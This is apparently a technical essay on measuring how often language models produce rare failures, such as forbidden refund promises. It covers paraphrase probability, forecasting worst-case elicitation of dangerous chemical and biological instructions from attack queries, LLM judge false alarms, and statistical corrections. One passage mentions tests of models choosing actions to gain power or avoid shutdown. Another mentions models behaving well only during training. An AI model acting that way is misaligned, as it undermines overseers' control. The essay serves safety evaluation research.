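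The standard tokenization's share of a text's probability shrinks as the text gets longer. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, Chirkova and colleagues found that including the other tokenizations adds 0.005 bits per character to the log-probability. At that average rate, the standard tokenization has about 71% of a 100-character sentence's probability but only 3% of a 1,000-character passage's. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that if every string gets only the probability of its standard tokenization, the probabilities of all strings can add up to less than 1.

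Sampling doesn't reliably recover the missing probability. Pohl and colleagues listed up to 1,000 distinct nonstandard spellings of each text and added their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the nonstandard total. They then estimated the same total by importance sampling, also with 1,000 samples. Depending on the model and dataset, between 52% and 83% of those estimates fell below the lower bound, so they were too low. The estimates involved no judge, because every sampled spelling was known to be correct.

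When the text can change too, one version often has a much smaller share of the total probability. Llama 1 13B continues the passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.1431, but a wider search by Cooper and colleagues found that continuations within five token edits have a total probability of at least 0.716, so the exact text has at most a fifth of the total. They calculated this share for every passage that a model reproduces with a total probability of at least 0.001. The median was 27.5% for Llama 2 7B on *Gatsby* and 0.03% for OLMo 2 7B on Wikipedia. The true shares may be smaller because the totals are lower bounds.

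A correction measured on one model may not fit another model in the same family. The median share falls as model size increases for Llama 2 on *Gatsby*, but rises slightly with size for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia. Cooper and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

Their results also contain real versions of the reversal. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 *Gatsby* passages fall below the 0.001 threshold when only the exact text counts and above it when near copies count too. In 80.3% of these, the exact text has probability zero, and in some such cases the near copies total more than 0.85. A ranking by exact text would put those passages at the very bottom. The difference can be as small as a space after a dash. (The zeros are partly a product of the 40-token sampling limit.)

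A single exact wording probably carries more of a meaning's probability when the model has memorized the passage, because the model then concentrates its probability on one version and close variants of it. A model that breaks a refund policy has no original to reproduce, so its wording may well vary more.

### Wordings in competition

Researchers first ran into this problem with multiple-choice tests, where they commonly computed the probability a language model gave each listed answer and took the highest as the model's choice. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method penalizes answers with many good wordings. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the option reads "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets the higher probability. All the ways of naming the United States share a limited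 amount of probability, and the rare ones get little of it.

Small differences in wording can greatly change an answer's probability. In another of their examples, the model has to explain why a bar closed. The answer "it was 3 AM" has a log-probability of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" has one of about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first answer is about 55 times as likely as the second, although both explain the closing equally well.

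Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a generic cue, such as the word "because" alone. This raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it can't fix a ranking of prompts by the probability of one fixed sentence. That sentence's probability after the generic cue is the same for every prompt, so dividing by it leaves the order unchanged.

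They also reversed the test, giving the model each possible reason and scoring the same fixed text, "the bar closed", after it. The text then had a log-probability of about −12 after both times of night. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that this removes the competition, because only one string gets a score. But it removes only the competition between listed answers. The fixed text still competes with every other way the model could continue, so ranking prompts by the probability of a fixed sentence can still fail. It fails in the refund example because message A leads the model to other wordings far more often than B does.

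According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition can't change which answer wins if the probability of all unlisted text is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. If "USA" has probability 0.5, "Canada" has 0.2 and everything else has at most 0.3, the unlisted wordings of "Canada" can't overtake "USA". The same reasoning applies to comparing two prompts, but rare failures almost never meet the condition. When a sentence has probability 10⁻⁶, nearly all the probability belongs to other text, and someone would have to show that almost none of that text contains the failure.

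Another response is to convert token probabilities into a different quantity. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model treats a word as an acceptable continuation. After "A computer is not an", a small model gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because about 53 other words are also plausible. Adjusting for the number of alternatives gives a score of 0.58. That score is a reasonable measure of whether the word fits, but the model still produces "airplane" only about once in 180 samples, so an estimate of how often a failure will happen has to use the unadjusted probability.

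### The probability left over

The direct solution is to group phrases by meaning and add up their probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example with two phrases that both call for urgent treatment of a patient. Under one prompt, "urgent review" has probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" has 0.15. Under a reworded prompt with the same information, their probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The first phrase's share of the meaning's probability drops from 75% to 33%, while the total stays at 0.60.

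Dixon also keeps a separate category for answers that express none of the listed meanings. Their total probability is the unexpressed mass. When the probabilities come from a finite list of phrases, the leftover probability also includes unlisted wordings of the listed meanings. Providers of commercial models often report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, and Dixon stresses that the probability of a missing continuation is unknown, not zero.

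Dixon compares the listed meanings by dividing each one's probability by the total for the list. The smaller that total, the more this step magnifies errors. If the listed meanings have a total probability of at least m₀, and errors in grouping and scoring the phrases add up to e, the total error in the resulting probabilities is at most 2e/m₀. With e = 0.03, this limit is 0.075 when the list covers 80% of the probability and 0.30 when it covers 20%.

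That is useful for choosing between common diagnoses, but it doesn't help much in estimating the probability of a rare failure. With a limit of 0.075, the estimate can be zero whether the failure has probability 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻². Dividing by the total probability of the listed answers can also mislead. Suppose the list contains only refund promises, with total probability 10⁻⁶, and refusals, with total probability 10⁻³. Dividing makes a promise appear to have probability of about 10⁻³, a thousand times more than the model gives it.

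Adding up the probabilities of known wordings can prove that a risk is at least a certain size, but it is a poor way to show that the risk is small. For rare failures, it is therefore better to also report the leftover probability, which belongs to answers not yet identified as failures or as harmless. If the listed promises total 10⁻⁶ and known harmless answers total 0.98, the probability of failure is between 10⁻⁶ and 0.02. Lowering the upper limit to 10⁻⁵ would require identifying harmless answers that cover 99.999% of the probability.

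### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues made the most extensive use of exact sentences in place of a dangerous meaning. They wanted to use a few hundred or a thousand test queries to predict how a model would behave on tens of thousands. The outputs they targeted were useful instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries to draw out the instructions, and the researchers discarded any queries that contained the revealing keyword.

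Their three stand-ins for the dangerous meaning relate to it differently:

- The probability of the fixed sentence is a lower bound on the probability of useful instructions, assuming the sentence itself is useful. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it misses correct answers as similar as the same sentence with its parts reordered.
- The probability of the keyword, given the words before it in that sentence, is not a bound of any kind. If the model would begin its answer with those words once in a billion times but then produce the keyword 90% of the time, this measure is 0.9. It represents the risk from an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.
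- The share of sampled answers with the keyword anywhere covers many wordings at once.

The forecast assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. It takes three steps:

1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
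3. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The result is a forecast Q(n) for the highest elicitation probability among n queries:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

The slope a is negative, so k is positive and Q(n) rises with n. (Jones and colleagues print one intermediate formula with the opposite sign on b. This version follows from the line they fit.)

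For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast reduces it by a quarter of its current value for each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives probabilities of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 queries and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for 100,000.

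Extreme-value theory provides part of the justification. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions after rescaling. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that gives a straight line in step 2. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, which motivates the choice but does not prove it. They also assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Because the line is based on ten points, the forecast depends heavily on which queries are in the test set.

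They compared this Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and extrapolates. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Stand-in | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Fraction of queries above a threshold | Keyword after a given beginning | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
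| Aggregate risk | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The first row covers forecasts that use 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The Gumbel-tail method's average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline, though 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they give false reassurance. More test queries helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline.

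Jones and colleagues also tested a case with no paraphrases to miss, because the model answers with a single letter. They gave a model 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set its role) and asked it to choose between two lettered actions, one of which might gain it power or keep it from being shut down. The average error for the highest probability was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They caution that such choices may not reflect what a model does when it can answer freely.

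### The same forecast with sampled answers

Jones and colleagues repeated the forecast with the third stand-in to get closer to the real target. They used 10,000 queries in all and sampled 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 for substances where very few queries had produced the keyword. They kept only substances for which no query in an initial set of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more, since those are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

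The average error for the highest elicitation probability was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. This isn't comparable to the error of 1.7 for fixed sentences. A fixed sentence can have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so a forecast for it can be wrong by many powers of ten. A share of 500 sampled answers is either zero or at least 0.002, so two nonzero shares can't differ by more than 2.7 powers of ten. In this test, even assuming that the highest probability would stay at its level in the test set gave an average error of only 0.47.

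On an ordinary scale, the forecasts for fixed sentences instead had the smaller errors. Their average absolute errors were all below 0.02, while the main text gives 0.172 for the sampled test and the appendix gives 0.12. The fixed-sentence forecasts look accurate by this measure because the probabilities are so small. The tests also differed in the model, the choice of substances, some of the instructions for writing queries, and how far the forecasts extended. The sampled test went no further than 10,000 queries, and some of its forecasts were from 1,000 queries to another 1,000.

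Sampling adds another error. Suppose 10,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 0.01 and each gets 100 answers. The highest observed share will probably be 0.06 or 0.07 by chance alone. Because the method selects the highest shares, it tends to select ones that are too high by chance. The later queries used to check the forecast have the same problem.

The log-normal baseline couldn't run on this test because too many queries had a measured share of zero. The evidence for the method is therefore its lower error than the test-set maximum, 0.17 compared with 0.47. The forecast also predicted 75% of the cases that mattered most, in which the highest probability rose from below 0.5 in the test set to above 0.5 among the later queries. For the fraction of queries above a threshold, the average error was 0.76, close to the figures for the keyword after a given beginning.

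Searching for a keyword anywhere in the answer only approximates searching for a meaning. If the shop searched for "refund", it would count "We can't refund orders after thirty days" and miss "The money will be back on your card by Friday". False matches raise the estimate and misses lower it, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the meaning's probability. Jones and colleagues chose keywords for necessary ingredients or steps, which reduces misses. False matches are still possible, because a refusal or a warning can name an ingredient, some of the keywords are everyday English words, and an answer can contain the right keyword but be useless as instructions.

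### Level, ranking and tail

A sentence's probability is only a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. The factor between the two can be small, as for most tokenizations, or a million, as for message A.

A ranking of prompts by the probability of one wording also holds for the meaning if that wording's share of the meaning's probability varies less across prompts than the failure probabilities do. This is plausible when all the prompts ask for the same short fact and the answers have a similar form. It is much less plausible when some prompts ask for a story, a table or another language, because these change the wording without necessarily changing the danger. Jones and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the ranking holds, because they ran the fixed-sentence and sampled-answer tests on different models. Testing this would take both measurements on the same queries, and for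 rare failures that requires a way to estimate a prompt's failure probability with less compute than plain sampling.

The same doubt applies to decisions based on a ranking. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack queries under a fixed budget. They counted a choice as right if the chosen model found a query with a higher probability of producing the fixed sentence than the other model did. The forecasts chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner, and 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. But this measure could miss the better attacker if its queries drew out dangerous answers in many different wordings.

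The shape of the tail has more support. With sampled answers, many of the substances still gave the roughly straight line that the forecast needs, though not all did. So the same kind of formula may work for a meaning. The fitted numbers are another matter, even in the easiest case, where the sentence has the same share under every prompt. Suppose that share is one in a thousand, and take the earlier example, in which the sentence's highest probability rises from 10⁻⁸ in 100 queries to 10⁻⁶ in 1,000. The meaning's highest probability then rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. A developer can forecast the sentence and multiply by a thousand, or forecast the meaning directly:

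| Queries | Sentence forecast × 1,000 | Direct forecast for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.22 |

The first method's forecast for the sentence keeps rising toward 1, but the sentence's probability can never exceed one in a thousand, because that is its share of the failures. If the share also varies between prompts, the ten highest scores may come from prompts like B, which have one fixed reply, and the line then describes how common such prompts are. A forecast for a meaning therefore has to start from estimates of the meaning's own probability on each test query.

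## How can a program decide that a meaning occurred?

To estimate how often a language model makes forbidden refund promises, we need a program that returns 1 if an answer contains such a promise and 0 if it doesn't. Checking for a single token is trivial, but a program that checks for a meaning will sometimes be wrong. When forbidden promises are rare, the program's mistakes can outnumber them even if its error rate is very low.

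### From keywords to judge models

The simplest program searches for a keyword, as Jones and colleagues did, or for any word on a list. It is fast, and it can stop at the first match because later text can't remove a word that has already appeared. But it wrongly counts refusals that use a listed word and misses promises that don't. A longer list misses fewer promises but adds false matches.

A grammar describes whole sentences. It might allow "We", "I" or "Our team", then "will" or "can", then "refund", "reimburse" or "credit", then "you", "your order" or "your card". These eleven entries give 54 sentences, and a few more slots would bring the total into the millions. The grammar doesn't count refusals, because none of its sentences contains "can't", but it covers only the patterns its author thought of.

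Other programs compare meanings. Kuhn and colleagues group answers this way to compute semantic entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is about what to say:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, using a language model to decide whether each of the two implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Put the answer in a group if the implication holds both ways, and otherwise start a new group.
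4. Add up the probabilities in each group g and compute the entropy, −Σ P(g) log P(g).

The entropy is high when the answers spread over many meanings, which is a useful warning that the model may be making things up. But a rare failure barely changes it, since a meaning with probability 10⁻⁶ adds only about 0.000014 (with natural logarithms). The two-way test is also too narrow for an event like a forbidden promise, which covers many meanings. A one-way test that checks whether the answer implies that the customer will get money back fits better.

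A classifier gives each answer a score, and the program counts the answer as a failure if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. The threshold is therefore part of the event's definition, so two teams that use the same classifier with different thresholds are estimating different probabilities.

The most flexible option is to give another language model the refund policy, the customer's message and the answer, and ask whether the answer makes a promise that the policy forbids. Such a judge model can cope with paraphrase, negation and context, but it can also change without warning. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, checks its products with judge models. When a vendor upgraded one of these models, the pass rate for factual accuracy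 fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate. A usable definition of the event therefore has to fix the judge's version, instructions and sampling settings.

### The judge's YES as a target token

In the buggy-code example from Wu and Hilton, the event is that a judge model ends its reply with "YES". This formally turns a meaning back into a token. The tested model and the judge together make one larger system, which takes a prompt and eventually produces a single final token. Its probability is

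P(YES | x) = Σ P(y | x) × J(x, y), with the sum running over every answer y.

J(x, y) is the probability that the judge ends with "YES" after reading prompt x and answer y. If the judge replies immediately, one forward pass gives J exactly. If it reasons first, as in Wu and Hilton's example, J is itself a sum over many possible lines of reasoning, unless the judge always picks its most likely token.

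The larger system is harder to work with than the small models in the benchmark. One forward pass gives the probability of a token that comes right after a fixed prompt, but the probability of a meaning is a sum over possible answers, so the judge has to evaluate sampled text. If the YES rate is one in a million, naive sampling takes an average of about a million answers, each evaluated by the judge, to produce one YES.

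Gradients, which ITGIS and MHIS use to find better prompts, are also a problem. In the larger system, hundreds of chosen tokens lie between the prompt and the verdict. A slight change to the prompt's numerical representation either leaves those tokens as they were or replaces some of them outright, so there is no smooth path to differentiate along. It is possible to differentiate the average verdict instead. For a judge that reads only the answer,

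gradient of P(YES | x) = the average of J(y) × gradient of log P(y | x), with y drawn from the model.

But this estimate is also zero if J is 0 for every sampled answer. When the risk is one in a million, a thousand answers will almost never show which way to change the prompt. A judge that gives graded probabilities could help, but only if a rise from, say, 0.001 to 0.002 reflects real progress toward a failure.

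The most basic limitation is that the method estimates the probability of a verdict, so even an exact probability for "YES" could be far from how often the code has bugs. Wu and Hilton raise a version of this problem. To find out whether a model behaves well only during training, they suggest testing it on an extremely broad distribution of prompts, and they note that avoiding false positives would take "a very demanding definition of catastrophe", one that the model couldn't meet by accident.

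### When the text is not enough

A judge that saw only the answer would miss some failures, even if it read perfectly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. Whether confirming is a mistake depends on what is already in the cart. In another, "just confirm my order" refers to a proposal from several turns earlier. To check a quoted price, the judge would need the total from the ordering software.

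Zhang and colleagues compared the automatic check's findings with those of people who read the full conversations and the agent's actions. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in a larger batch that included the first. By the researchers' rough ratings, it did moderately well on problems visible in a single turn but caught almost none that depended on the whole session.

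Poor reading was only part of the cause. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation had failed ignored these scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Its failure rate of zero was correct for what it measured, but it didn't measure the failures people cared about.

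Giving a judge more context can create other errors. Five of MagicSchool's judge prompts had to check an answer against every instruction active in a conversation. Even the best version of each flagged between 2.23% and 20.72% of test cases, compared with a median of 0.04% for 21 narrower prompts. Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that writing a separate prompt for each of the most important instructions would be better.

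Running computer code may be more informative than reading it. A program can execute an agent's commands on a copy of the shop's systems and compare the files before and after. False alarms are unlikely because files rarely disappear by accident, but misses are still possible. For example, tests that don't include a leap year will pass code that fails on one.

Judging factual claims also requires outside information. "Your order qualifies for a refund" is false only if the order is more than thirty days old, so the judge needs the order date. Deception is even harder to judge, because a lie and an honest mistake can use exactly the same words and differ in what the model had reason to believe. A workable definition of deception must specify what counts as evidence of that, such as the order date appearing in the prompt.

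### False alarms set a floor

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If failures have probability p, then real failures contribute TPR × p to the flagged rate and harmless outputs contribute FPR × (1 − p). Adding these gives

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

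Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, the judge catches 90% of failures, and it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. The flagged rate is then 0.0010009. Real failures account for 0.0000009 of that, or about 0.09% of the flags. Anyone who took the flagged rate for the failure rate would be a thousand times too high. A model that never failed would have a flagged rate of 0.001, so the FPR is a floor under anything the judge can report. With the same p and TPR, a lower FPR gives these results:

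| FPR | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.09% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% |

(In the last row the flagged rate equals p only because the misses and the false alarms happen to cancel.)

When failures are rare, misses distort the estimate much less than false alarms do. A judge that catches half of all failures halves the estimate, however rare the failures are. The relative error from false alarms is about FPR/p, which grows without limit as the true failure rate p shrinks. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes a Pinterest system that estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. At a true rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.1% already makes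 about half of all flags false, so they tune their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms.

MagicSchool reduced its judges' FPR to roughly 0.09%. Its 21 judge prompts, each for one kind of failure, initially raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 artificial test cases, and only 24 were real. The team then chose the best judge model for each prompt, reworded most of the prompts so that only clear failures counted, and for many of them required several runs of the judge to agree. After these changes, the judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real and 45 were false, out of about 52,000 verdicts. At that FPR, a judge looking for a one-in-a-million failure would still raise about 900 false flags for each real one. The FPR on new cases may be higher, because the team used the same cases to choose its settings. The rewording also narrowed the event, so the new flagged rate no longer covers milder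 failures.

Repeating the judge can lower the FPR only so far, because runs of the same model on the same text tend to share mistakes. If three runs each had an FPR of 10⁻³ and made independent mistakes, all three would be wrong about only one harmless answer in a billion. But if the model misjudges the same 1 in 10,000 harmless answers on every run, no number of runs can bring the FPR below 10⁻⁴.

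Showing that a judge is good enough also takes a lot of work. To establish with 95% confidence that its FPR is below 10⁻⁷, the judge has to process about 3 × 10⁷ harmless outputs without a false flag, because (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ falls to 5% at that n. Labeling them all by hand at thirty seconds each would take 250,000 hours. But people need to label only the flagged outputs, because nearly all the model's outputs are harmless and an output without a flag can't be a false alarm. If the true failure rate is one in a million, though, thirty million outputs from the model would contain about thirty real failures, and the judge would flag about 27 of them. The sample needed to validate the judge would therefore already be large enough to measure the failure rate to within about 20% by naive sampling.

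The shop could save this effort by testing the judge on harmless answers from a different model, but a judge's error rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate of the judge Gemma 4 31B was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Assuming the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

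### Why importance sampling keeps the floor

The weights in importance sampling correct for drawing from the proposal q, so the average converges to the rate at which the judge flags the original model's outputs, including all its false alarms. Importance sampling can estimate this flagged rate of 0.0010009 very precisely, but it can't recover the true rate of 0.000001.

The best possible proposal for estimating how often the judge outputs "YES" draws only flagged answers, in proportion to their probability under the model. Every sample then has the same weight, which equals the flagged rate, so a single sample gives a perfect estimate of that rate. But only 0.09% of the samples are real failures. A search for answers with a high judge score moves toward this proposal, and it may find wrongly flagged text more easily than text that breaks the policy.

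A proposal built around real failures has a different weakness, which is that a single false flag can ruin the estimate. Suppose it produces forbidden promises half the time, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and harmless answers the other half, each with weight 2. A run of 1,000 samples has about 500 harmless answers, so with an FPR of 10⁻³, the chance of no false flags is about 61%. The estimate is then about 9 × 10⁻⁷, close to the true value. But one false flag adds 2/1000, which makes the estimate about 2,000 times too high.

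Pinterest's system has the same structure. It samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. The risk scores raise the share of sampled posts labeled as violations by a factor of 6 to 11, which makes the estimate more precise for the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues show that the reweighted estimate still converges to the flagged rate, which includes the language model's errors, weighted by views.

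### Having people check the flags

False alarms are easy to remove if people check the flagged samples. The estimate becomes

the average of [P(y | x) / q(y | x)] × flag × human label,

where the human label is 1 for a real failure and 0 for a false alarm. If the people make no mistakes, this converges to TPR × p, or 9 × 10⁻⁷ in the example. The floor is gone, and what remains is a slight underestimate.

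How much people have to check depends on the proposal. With the proposal that is ideal for finding flags, they would have to read about 111,000 answers to confirm 100 failures, compared with about 1,200 if the false positive rate were 10⁻⁵. With the proposal that produces forbidden promises half the time, nearly every flag is real, and the few with large weights are the most urgent to check. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate jumps, experts review the flagged posts that affect it most before anyone treats the change as real.

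Human reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter when failures are rare. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate on that test set was at least 2.7%. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed 2% of the false flags from a judge with a false positive rate of 10⁻³, the remaining false alarms would have a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the failure rate of 10⁻⁶. Flags with large weights should therefore go to several reviewers.

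Checking the flagged outputs doesn't correct for failures the judge missed. If a judge caught only 22% of failures, as Zhang and colleagues' automatic check did in its better batch, the checked estimate would be about 4.5 times too low. That batch had only nine problems, so the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 6% to 55%, and the right correction factor could be anywhere from 2 to 16. Searching the unflagged outputs for missed failures is impractical when failures are very rare. If one output in a million is a failure and the judge catches 90% of failures, only one unflagged output in ten million is a missed failure.

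Teams therefore write example failures to test their judges. MagicSchool wrote 570 severe cases, between 12 and 79 for each judge prompt, and the judges caught all of them with the final prompts. With 12 cases, a perfect score is still compatible with a true positive rate of 73.5%. The cases were also unambiguous by design, so the judges may do worse on subtler failures.

People can also find the judge's misses by taking a proposal that often produces real failures and labeling a random portion of its samples, both flagged and unflagged. In the example above, 200 labeled samples would include about 100 forbidden promises, about ten of which the judge missed. This method can find misses only among the wordings that the proposal tends to produce.

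### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Statistical corrections try to remove the judge's errors from the total without checking every flag. The oldest is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from the study of medical screening tests, which solves the flagged-rate equation for p:

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Correcting the flagged rate for the judge's known error rates works well for common events. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and it flags 48% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.48 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

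For a one-in-a-million failure, the correction subtracts an FPR of 0.001 from a flagged rate of 0.0010009, so tiny errors in either rate overwhelm the difference. To get within about 10% of p, both rates need a standard error of around 10⁻⁷. Measuring the FPR that precisely takes about 10¹¹ harmless outputs, a thousand times as many outputs as naive sampling would need with a perfect judge.

The false-positive floor also affects estimates of much higher rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge wrongly marked three of 94 pairs known to be different as similar, an FPR of 3.2%. The study set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the flagged rate was below 3.2%. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with an FPR anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so the cutoff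 is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correction formula also fails when a check never flags anything, because the TPR and FPR are then both zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. It takes the judge's flagged rate on a large set of outputs and subtracts the average difference between the judge's and people's labels on a smaller set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for large samples this is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and that a tuned version, PPI++, is the best possible under their assumptions. The main assumption is that the human-labeled outputs are chosen at random. On real comparisons between chatbots, PPI++ and two equivalent methods gave 90% confidence intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76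 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The true rates in those comparisons were close to one half, and their simulations covered rates from 0.1 to 0.9.

Labeling a random sample of outputs is of little use for rare failures. A sample of ten thousand would probably include no failures and about ten wrongly flagged outputs. The correction would then subtract about 0.001 from the estimate, with a standard error of 0.0003. That standard error is 300 times the failure rate being estimated.

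*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this kind of noise by restricting the TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels make plausible, and finding the values within them that best fit all the data. On real datasets, this lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%. A version that also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by about 30% when human labels were scarce. Incorrect ranges can bias the estimate, and Shen and colleagues show that errors in the FPR dominate this bias when failures are rare. Their synthetic tests used failure rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

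They also give a formula for how much a judge can help without such restrictions, and it applies to PPI++ as well. With p at 10⁻⁶, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 10⁻³, even unlimited judge labels reduce the variance by only 0.08% compared with the human labels alone. If the FPR were 10⁻⁷, the reduction would be 81%, but even then, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 19 million random human labels.

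A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. They use human labels to estimate the judge's error rates, then use those rates to convert the failure limit into a limit on how often the judge flags outputs. They lower this second limit to allow for uncertainty in the estimates, and a model passes if its flagged rate is below the lowered limit. For large samples, the chance of passing a model that exceeds the failure limit stays near a chosen level, such as 5%. Their main illustration uses a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They caution that the approximations may lose precision for rare failures.

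At a limit of one in a million, the test would have almost no power. Suppose the FPR is 10⁻³ and the developer has estimated it from a million harmless outputs. The allowance for uncertainty is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵, far more than the difference of 9 × 10⁻⁷ between a perfect model and one exactly at the limit. Even a model that never fails would pass only about 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when adding a judge is better than using the human labels alone. For a model near this limit and a judge with a TPR of 0.9, the FPR must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the judge has to raise false alarms less often than the model fails.

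None of these tests comes near a rate of one in a million, and the calculations suggest that the corrections can't reach it with random human labels unless the judge's FPR is already below p. A more promising approach is an extension outlined by Chen and colleagues, in which the chance that a person labels an output may depend on the judge's verdict. People could then label every flagged output and a small random share of the rest. With a hundred million outputs, p at 10⁻⁶ and a TPR of 0.9, the judge would flag about 90 real failures and miss about ten. Labeling 1% of the unflagged outputs would mean reading about a million answers, with roughly a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten. Each one found would count as a hundred failures, which would more than double the estimate.

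## Can a less safe variant reveal a model's failure rate?

A language model that promises a forbidden refund once in a million answers may have a less safe variant that does so once in ten. The variant could be an earlier version from before safety training, or the same model with its internal activations altered while it writes. It fails often enough to study, but we want the original model's failure rate. Importance sampling estimates that rate by weighting each of the variant's failures by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the variant. Extrapolation measures how the failure rate falls at intermediate points between the variant and the original model, then extends the trend to the original.

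### The cost of a poor match

Importance sampling is trivial for one exact string. If the proposal always outputs "We will refund you", one sample is enough, and its weight is the sentence's probability under the original model.

For a meaning, the proposal has to produce many wordings, and in about the right proportions. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove how much a mismatch costs. For a rare event E, the number of samples needed is roughly

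exp(KL(p(·|E) ‖ q)).

Here p(·|E) is the distribution of the original model's failures, and q is the proposal. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly q matches that distribution:

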